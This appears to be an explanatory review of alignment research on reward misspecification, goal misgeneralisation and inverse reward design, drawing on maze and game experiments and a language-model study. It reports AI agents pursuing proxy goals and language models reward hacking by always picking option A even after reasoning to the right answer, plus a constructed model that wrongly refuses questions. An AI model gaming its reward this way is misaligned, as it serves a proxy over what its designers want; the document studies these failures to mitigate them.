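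Abrupt drops are a problem for anyone who increases an agent's capability gradually and watches for warning signs. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On their scale, 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. One detector scored 88% on the pandemic proxy that ignored political cost, but 57% on a traffic proxy that measured speed in too small an area. Another scored 75% on that traffic proxy and 45% on the pandemic one. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, so a designer would have to know what kind of fault to expect before choosing one.

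## What the trained agent adds: goals that fit the training data

Suppose the designer gets the reward function right. The household robot earns 1 point for emptying the laundry basket and nothing for anything else, which is what families want in every home. In the training flat, the basket always stands beside the bathroom door, so a robot that has learned to go to the basket earns the same reward as one that has learned to go to the bathroom door. The reward therefore doesn't determine which of these robots training produces. In a home with the basket in the bedroom, the robot that learned to go to the bathroom door still goes there and earns nothing.

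A robot that made a new plan in each home would avoid this mistake, because it would compare the rewards of its options before acting. A trained robot acts on its policy, which the reward function shaped only in the training environments. The designer could still use the reward function to measure the failure in the new home, but the function no longer affects what the robot does.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem formally. Training is *goal-environment ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training environment. If the goals diverge enough in some other environment, then some highly capable agent behaves perfectly in training and very badly in that environment. The proof shows only that such an agent exists, not how likely training is to produce it.

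This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by how a trained model behaves in a new environment. The model must be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. A "goal" here is just a task that the behaviour performs well, so the definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

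Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a flawed specification by separating three objectives: what the designers want, what they write down, and what best describes the system's behaviour. A mismatch between the first two is a fault in the reward function, as in the mop bucket and wet road examples. Goal misgeneralisation is a mismatch between the second and third.

### The coin, the gem and the keys

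*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues modified video games that generate their levels at random, and typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

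Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin, and it scored almost the same as with a visible one, so it was probably collecting coins by accident.

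A little variety was less effective in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner in training, the mouse went to that corner in tests, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner in training. The mouse improved, but it still relied partly on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

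In another version of the maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The agent had only seen yellow and the line shape together, so it could not have learned from its training reward which one mattered.

In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

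Shah and colleagues found a similar failure involving an interaction between features. Their agent gains 1 point per apple, loses 1 when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, did not make this mistake.

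Shah, Krakovna and colleagues built most of the examples in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022) to produce the failure, but one arose by accident in earlier work on agents that learn by watching others. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

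### Why one goal and not another

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are easier than the intended one, either because those goals depend on simpler features or because they offer more frequent signs of progress. For example, "move right" is simpler than "find the coin", and an agent picks up a key more often than it opens its last chest.

When several goals fit the training data, a small initial advantage may determine which one the agent learns. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple model in which an agent is a weighted mixture of fixed policies and training changes only the weights. They prove that the weight of any policy earning less than the highest training reward shrinks towards zero. Among policies tied for the highest reward, any that starts with more weight than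 another increases its lead throughout training. If moving right and finding the coin always earn the same reward, training in this model amplifies whichever started with more weight.

Different parts of one agent can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped at the wall. It moved straight through all 114 times, so an engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have been wrong.

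### What agents pursue when the objects are new

These experiments tested only a few agents and objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested many combinations of colour and shape to find out whether they could predict an agent's goal from its training.

Brown and Young's agents moved around random eight-by-eight mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and an episode ended after at most 200 steps. There were 12 goal objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training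 and 96 with two, or 108 in total.

For the tests, they added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. The agents in this main set had never trained with two objects in a maze, so they could have behaved erratically.

Instead, their choices were mostly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

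P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the scores. A lead of 100 points, for example, means a probability of 64%. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the more popular object 89.73% of the time, leaving out near-ties. This figure is an average over almost 300 agents, including others that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

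If preferences had been circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could have predicted them this well. Coherence makes a wrong goal more harmful because the agent pursues it consistently, but it also makes the goal easier to study, because 24 scores summarise most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. This variation may explain why Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape with their yellow line, although both teams used broadly similar image-processing networks.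 It would be risky to assume that agents generalise by shape, or by colour, without testing the particular features involved.

Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses, but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to others. An agent's latest task therefore doesn't fully predict what it will pursue.

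The first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. When an agent that already pursued red objects trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger and it learned much less about crosses than a new agent would have. So the order of training made a large difference when the two goals shared a feature, but little otherwise.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

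Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the 4.8 million parameters of each real agent with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those ten.

It starts by assigning each object a value. The vector φ has ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 elsewhere. The value is

v = φ·Sw

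where w holds the agent's ten numbers and S is a matrix that sets how easily the agent learns about each feature. S also allows for spillover, since training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another.

The model then turns values into choices. Faced with objects a and b, the agent reaches a with probability

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

and the 1 stands for reaching neither.

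To simulate a stage of training on a goal object g, the model repeatedly adjusts w to increase

J = P(g) + τh(P(g))

Here h is the entropy, which is largest when P(g) is one half. The entropy term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets the term's strength. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ if there is no second object in the maze. The second stage starts from the w that the first stage produced.

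Finally, Brown and Young choose S, τ and the starting value of w to make the predictions match the agents' observed choices as closely as possible. This takes 57 numbers, which are the same for all agents.

A simplified calculation shows why early goals persist. Suppose there is no spillover, every feature starts at zero, and each stage runs until the goal's value reaches 1.43, which is 1/τ for the fitted τ of about 0.7. Each stage then adds the difference between the goal's current value and 1.43, split between the goal's two features in proportion to their strengths, meaning how easily the agent learns about them. The fitted strengths are roughly 9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond.

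| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

In the third row, red is already worth 0.80 when the second stage begins, so the shortfall is only 0.63, and the cross gains two thirds of it. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. If this agent were offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, it would reach the diamond 43% of the time and the cross 35%, although its latest training was on crosses. With the stages reversed, it would reach the cross 51% of the time and the diamond 30%.

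The same thing happens in animal learning. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that is later added to the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles a standard theory of such conditioning.

They measured the model's error as the average divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect, and compared it with several alternatives:

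| Method of prediction | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.368 |
| Using only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| No spillover between features | 0.177 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible if feature values add up | 0.125 |
| Best possible with any score for each object | 0.092 |

The last two rows are limits, which Brown and Young found by fitting each agent's observed choices directly. The model's error is nearly four fifths of the way from random guessing to the lower limit. Its error was almost as low (0.153) on training histories it had not been fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the agents with two stages fairly well, with an error of 0.185.

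For individual choices, it picked the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures leave out near-ties and include data used in the fitting.

The order of the stages contributes surprisingly little overall, since a model that ignores it does nearly as well. The gap between the two limits reflects how much the value of a colour depends on the shape it comes with. This gap is small compared with the whole range, so these agents' preferences were mostly additive. Brown and Young warn that this may not hold for goals with a more complex structure.

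The model needs data on how agents of the same kind learn about the features in question, which limits its practical use. Collecting that data requires training and testing many agents, which is feasible for mazes but expensive for anything large. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per history.

### Training where the goals disagree

A designer who can't predict which goal an agent will learn could try training it in environments that rule out the wrong goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how to find such environments when they are rare.

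They call an unintended goal that the agent might learn a *proxy goal*, as distinct from the proxy reward, which the designer writes. A level of the game is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *C-distinguishing* if some optimal policy for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true reward. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1.

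Ordinary training only approximately maximises average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the best possible reward in the other 99%, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this mouse, which would get almost no reward in homes where the cheese is never in the corner.

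Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If α is no greater than ε, training that gets within ε of the best average can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC of the true reward after deployment. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Λ is a distribution of levels and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on it. In effect, an adversary repeatedly chooses the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere, and training then uses only those levels, even if they were 1% of the original mix.

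The guarantee holds because the adversary could have chosen the distribution of levels that the policy meets in deployment. The policy's regret there is therefore no greater than its worst-case regret. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε after deployment, however much the mix of levels differs from the one in training.

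The adversary looks for high regret rather than just low reward because otherwise it could fill training with mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest expected reward can lead to goal misgeneralisation.

In practice, the adversary is a program with limited abilities. The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with two such programs. One, a form of *prioritised level replay*, samples levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small edits to these. The researchers used three games (cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests) and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%.

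Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some at even lower shares. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero when it had the exact regret of each level.

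Computing the exact regret requires knowing the best possible score, which the researchers could work out for small mazes. A more realistic method substitutes the highest score the agent has reached in that level. This failed in the game with keys and chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the method underestimated both the best possible score and the regret. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

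The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because they first had to find one. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, such as by moving the cheese. Creating them requires a simulator that can vary the right feature, and a designer who never thought of moving the laundry basket may not have built one.

The guarantee also assumes that the reward function is right in the rare levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong there. The additive driving reward, for example, scored fast driving on a wet road at +2 and slow driving at −1, so a car that slowed down in the rain would have a regret of 3. The adversary would choose wet roads, and the car would learn to speed on them. Minimax training can therefore correct a badly learned goal, but if the reward function is wrong, it makes the agent follow that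 function more reliably.

### Telling a bad reward from a badly learned goal

In the clearest cases, comparing the rewards for the bad behaviour and a good alternative shows whether the reward function is at fault. The CoinRun agent got 0 for running past the coin and would have got 10 for collecting it, so its reward function was fine, whereas the reward function of the robot with the mop bucket was not.

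An agent might also score low because it is incompetent. To distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path is explained by an attempt to reach some square of a grid and by a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. They tested the method on paths whose nature they already knew. The probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for an agent heading to the old location of its goal and 0.07 for an agent that mostly wandered at random. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

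Changing one feature and watching what happens is often more practical, as with the invisible coin and the passable wall. Another option is to retrain. Shah and colleagues trained a second agent directly on the long episodes with the same reward function, and this agent did not hoard shields. If it had still hoarded them despite being well trained, the reward function would probably have been the cause.

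*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method for training agents whose policies are decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of simple tests, so people can read the policy directly, which is far harder with most neural networks. In a small grid world where the goal and the lava never moved, the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal.

A reward function that rewards only yellow lines assigns 0 to both the yellow gem and the red line, so comparing their scores doesn't show which is the better choice. The designer may well prefer one of them, but has not specified this anywhere. The mistake, if there is one, is due as much to the reward function not distinguishing between new combinations as to the agent's learning.

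The distinction also depends on what counts as the reward function. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns weights from Alice's past choices and then books flights for her. She twice chose a nonstop overnight flight over flights with a stop. Her true weights fit these choices, but so do weights of +1 for price, −5 for a stop and +2 for flying overnight. With the second set, the assistant buys her expensive overnight flights. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the training signal, matching Alice's choices, was correct. If engineers then used those weights to train another agent, that agent would have a bad reward function.

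More training in the new environments should help if the agent has learned the wrong goal from a good reward function, but it may make the behaviour worse if the reward function itself is bad.

### From mazes to language models

Toy mazes are useful because the experimenter knows the correct reward, controls which features occur together and can train hundreds of agents. Experiments in them show that goal misgeneralisation can happen and help explain how, but they can't show how common it is in large systems or whether a language model would respond more to shape than to colour. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about their own examples, many of which they designed to produce failures.

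In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment on language models that closely resembles the coin experiment. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems and rewarded correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

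The smaller models often learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, which is close to guessing. After training on shuffled options, the same model got about 67% right. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94% of the time, so size alone did not prevent the problem. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest ones.

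Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of problems according to a language model that judged the reasoning, but on 19% according to a program that checked the final number. The true rate is uncertain, but by either measure the model kept some of its mathematical ability while following the wrong goal, just as the CoinRun agent still dodged obstacles.

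Barzdukas and colleagues produced a more extreme failure by building the competing policies into a small model. They first trained it to respond half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero, because training had selected Alice along with her refusals. Barzdukas and colleagues describe such models as existence proofs that may not resemble naturally arising failures.

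Early training also had lasting effects on the language models, as it had in Brown and Young's mazes. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned to choose A and trained them for another 200 steps with the answer options shuffled. Several recovered on maths, but two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other school and university subjects.

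## Treating the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants

The robot with the mop bucket crossed the carpet because it followed its reward weights exactly as given, including a carpet weight that its training had never really tested. It could instead have treated the weights as evidence and worked out which other weights the designer might have meant.

Inverse reward design treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to the way people interpret language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. A robot can interpret a reward function in a similar way, by considering what else the designer could have written and which environments the designer had in mind.

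### The assumption and the formula

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy reward if it leads to behaviour with a higher true reward in the training environment. How well the proxy works in other environments does not affect this probability.

Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and M̃ the training environment. A robot that optimises w̃ in M̃ produces certain average feature counts, written φ̃. If the true weights are w, the true reward of this behaviour is w·φ̃, and the probability that the designer would write w̃ is

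P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The number β measures how good the designer is at the job. With β = 0, every proxy is equally likely, and with a very large β the designer almost always picks one of the best. The normalising constant Z̃(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It sums the same exponential over every proxy w̃′ the designer could have written, where φ̃′ stands for the feature counts that w̃′ leads to:

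Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate for the true weights once the robot has seen the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave each candidate beforehand.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the robot as more likely to choose better trajectories, but not certain to choose the best one. For simplicity, the examples below assume that it always does.

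### Crossing a park

Suppose a robot has to cross a park. The path covers six cells of dirt, and a shortcut covers two cells of dirt and two of grass. The designer gives dirt a weight of −1 and grass a weight of −3, so the path scores −6, the shortcut scores −8, and the robot takes the path.

We assume the true dirt weight is −1 and the true grass weight is −1, −3 or −5, each with a prior probability of one third. We also set β to 1 and assume that half of the designer's available proxies lead to each route.

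| True grass weight | True reward, path | True reward, shortcut | Likelihood of a proxy that leads to the path | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 | 6% |
| −3 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 | 44% |
| −5 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 50% |

The designer's choice of −3 is evidence only that the path is better than the shortcut. That would also be true with a weight of −5, so the posterior does not favour −3 just because the designer wrote it. For a more reliable designer, with β = 3, the posterior probabilities would be 0.1%, 50% and 50%.

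The path contains no grass, so the numerator is exp(−6) for every candidate. The grass weight therefore affects the result only through the normalising constant, which includes a term for the shortcut the robot would have taken if the designer had written a different proxy.

### When training contains no lava

The robot now moves to a park with lava in it. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, whatever the other weights are.

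The training park had no lava, so the lava count of every route there is zero, and the true reward of any route is

w·φ = w_dirt φ_dirt + w_grass φ_grass + w_lava × 0

The lava weight drops out of the numerator and out of every term in the normalising constant. The likelihood is therefore the same for all three lava weights, and each keeps its prior probability of one third. Even if the designer wrote a lava weight of zero, this is not evidence that lava is harmless.

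Grass is different because the robot could have walked on it in training but avoided it, which is evidence about that feature's weight. Training provides no such evidence about features the robot never encountered.

The reward function gives no more evidence about whether the designer values a feature that was always present in training than about one that was always absent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of a feature to every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and the normalising constant. For example, if a radio played throughout training, the robot would have learned nothing about whether the owner likes the radio.

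### Features that always occurred together

The same calculation works for new combinations of familiar features. Suppose the household robot clears away mugs, and its reward has two features, whether a mug is on the table and whether it is dirty. In the training flat, every mug was both on the table and dirty. The designer gave "on the table" a weight of +2 and "dirty" a weight of 0.

A trajectory that clears m mugs has a count of m for both features, so its true reward is

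w_table m + w_dirty m = (w_table + w_dirty) m

Only the sum of the two weights appears in the likelihood. (If the second feature had always been c times the first, the likelihood would depend only on w₁ + c·w₂.) Training can therefore provide evidence about the sum, but how it divides between the two features depends entirely on the prior. These four candidates all have a sum of +2, so the evidence cannot separate them:

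| Weight on "on the table" | Weight on "dirty" | Dirty mug on the table | Clean mug on the table | Dirty mug on the sofa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

All four candidates agree about dirty mugs on the table, but they differ on clean mugs laid out for guests and on dirty mugs on the sofa. Nobody had to list these combinations in advance, because the robot can identify them when it meets them by checking whether the remaining candidates differ.

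Interactions between features are harder to handle. In the earlier example, the designer never saw the car drive fast on a wet road. Suppose this was because a speed limiter kept it slow on the wet test track. If the candidate rewards contain only speed and wetness, training is evidence that speed has a positive weight, and every candidate with a positive speed weight gives more reward for speeding in the rain. The car will therefore be wrongly confident that it should speed in the rain.

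If we add the product of speed and wetness as a third feature, its count is zero on every training trajectory, so its weight keeps its prior distribution, as the lava weight did. The car is then uncertain about speeding in the rain, as it should be. The designer doesn't need to know the product's weight, or even suspect that it matters, because the written reward can give it a weight of zero.

Software could automatically add all 190 pairwise products of 20 features. This would be much easier than setting 190 weights, but it would make every new pair of features a source of uncertainty, including the harmless ones. If each product weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, ten new pairs alone give a situation's reward a standard deviation of about 3.2.

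### Two approximations to the normalising constant

The park example had only two routes to consider, but in a realistic problem the designer could have written an enormous number of proxies, and finding the feature counts for each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use two approximations.

One is to sample proxies at random. The robot plans with each sampled proxy wᵢ in the training environment, records the feature counts φᵢ, and computes

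Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φ_w comes from planning with the candidate w. The researchers found that including this term helped. This makes sense because the designer's choice should be judged against the candidate's own best behaviour. A random sample alone might contain only bad proxies, and then almost anything the designer wrote would look like an excellent choice.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with one over trajectories:

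Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

The resulting posterior is the one used in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method of estimating a reward function from demonstrations. In effect, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. It does not use the written weights for anything else. The more the robot trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it counts.

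### Planning for the worst case

Having a posterior is no protection if the robot plans with the average reward. Because the reward is linear,

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

so maximising the average over all candidates is the same as maximising one reward function with the average weights. The uncertainty disappears from the calculation. Suppose that in the new park the direct route covers two cells of dirt and one of lava, and the way round covers six cells of dirt.

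| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lava | −12 | −2 | +8 | −2 | −12 |
| Around it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The average favours crossing the lava and the worst case favours going around it.

Hadfield-Menell defended the worst-case approach in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He explained that, as far as the robot knows, the unfamiliar red cells could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its goal. People expect otherwise because they know that unpleasant surprises can be catastrophic. A prior could include this knowledge. For example, if the lava weight were −100 with probability 10%, +10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, its average would be −9 and the direct route would score −11, so even a robot that plans with the average would go around. Planning for the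 worst case gives similar protection without a precise prior for disasters.

The planning rule in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is to draw a set of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward under any of them is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over wᵢ of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

A more cautious variant takes the minimum separately at each step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₛ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s), summing over the states s in ξ

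Suppose one candidate has weights of −10 for lava and +10 for ice, and another has the reverse. A route with one cell of each scores 0 under both candidates, so the first rule detects no risk. The per-step rule uses the first candidate for the lava and the second for the ice, so it scores the route at −20.

The per-step rule worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison, although it may seem too pessimistic because no single candidate gives both terrains a weight of −10. It probably did better because it needs fewer samples. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each independently has a 10% chance of a heavy penalty in any one sample. The per-step rule only requires each terrain to get a heavy penalty in at least one sample, which will almost certainly happen among 100 samples. The chance that at least one of those samples heavily penalises all three terrains is only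 about 10%. The per-step rule also keeps the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, since each state again has its own reward.

### A reference point for caution

Both rules have a further problem. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took him a long time to find out why.

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the evidence cannot determine the constant, and each sampled candidate has an arbitrary one. Suppose candidate A gives two actions rewards of 5 and 2, and candidate B gives them 1 and 4. The actions' worst-case rewards across the two candidates are 1 and 2, so the robot chooses the second action. If we add 10 to both of B's rewards, the second action is still 3 points better under B, but the worst cases become 5 and 2, so the robot chooses the first action.

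The remedy is to compare each reward with a reference value cᵢ and maximise the minimum of wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference values:

- The value of the initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- The value of the training behaviour, wᵢ·φ̃, which makes it try to reproduce the feature counts it had in training.
- A value based on all the trajectories available, which makes it prefer a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

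The training behaviour worked best. The researchers think this is because their training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like one it had taken before. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it is uncertain how to act, and someone has to choose that reference point. Standing still is a reasonable fallback when the robot meets a rabbit in the hallway, but not when it is holding a pan over a flame.

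### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a set of randomly generated grid maps. The robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, both when it used inverse reward design and when it took the proxy reward literally.

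In the simplest version, the reward had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. Since the training maps gave no information about the lava weight, the cautious robot went around the lava.

A second version tested features that occur together in training but not afterwards. The robot had two sensors, each of which classified every cell as dirt, grass or target. They always agreed in training, but in the test maps the first sensor classified lava as grass and the second classified it as target. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. With inverse reward design, a reward based on the first sensor was as likely to be the intended one as the reward the designer had written, so the robot preferred a target on which the sensors agreed. This is the same problem as in the mugs example, and the same inference handled it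 without modification.

Both versions are unrealistically convenient, because a designer who has forgotten about lava is unlikely to build a feature for it. The other two versions therefore replaced the terrain features with 50 numbers per cell, which varied randomly around a different average for each terrain. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and never considered lava.

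In one of these versions, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The cautious robot again largely avoided lava, about as well as in the simpler versions, even though no feature stands for lava. This is possible because the three known terrains, if we ignore the random variation within each, can fix the reward in at most three of the 50 dimensions. Lava will almost certainly differ from them in some of the other 47, where the candidate rewards disagree.

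In the last version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its output. Every method did much worse. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier has a 20% chance of mistaking each one for the target, there is a 67% chance that it mistakes at least one. The classifier also makes the inference harder, because its output is not a linear function of the original numbers. The robot then has to find a linear reward that reproduces the training behaviour while also estimating how uncertain that reward is.

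This last result matters for real robots because once the camera software has labelled the rabbit a cushion, the reward function no longer has the information that the object was unfamiliar. A designer using inverse reward design should probably apply it to the camera's measurements, or at least to the classifier's confidence, rather than to the final label.

The experiments are a proof of concept. A robot that never moved would also have avoided all the lava, so the share of runs that entered lava doesn't measure how much reward the robot gave up by being cautious. The researchers' software generated the proxies, rather than people designing them for real tasks, and a reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked for a test on a real problem with a human-designed reward. Ratner and colleagues partly met this request in their studies of separate rewards, which used the same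 model of the designer.

### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids lava.

In the park, going around the unfamiliar cell saves 6 points if the cell is worth −10, but loses 4 if it is worth 0 and 14 if it is worth +10. If the three values are equally likely, going around loses 4 points per trip on average. It is better on average only if the chance of −10 is above 60%, assuming that the other two values remain equally likely. If the worst value were −100 instead of −10, a chance of about 9% would be enough. Worst-case planning is therefore sensible where surprises can be disastrous, but it gives up too much reward in a task like sorting laundry.

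The loss also grows with the number of unfamiliar things. If a home differs from the training flat in many small ways, every route might contain something the robot has never encountered, and the worst case would then be bad whatever the robot did.

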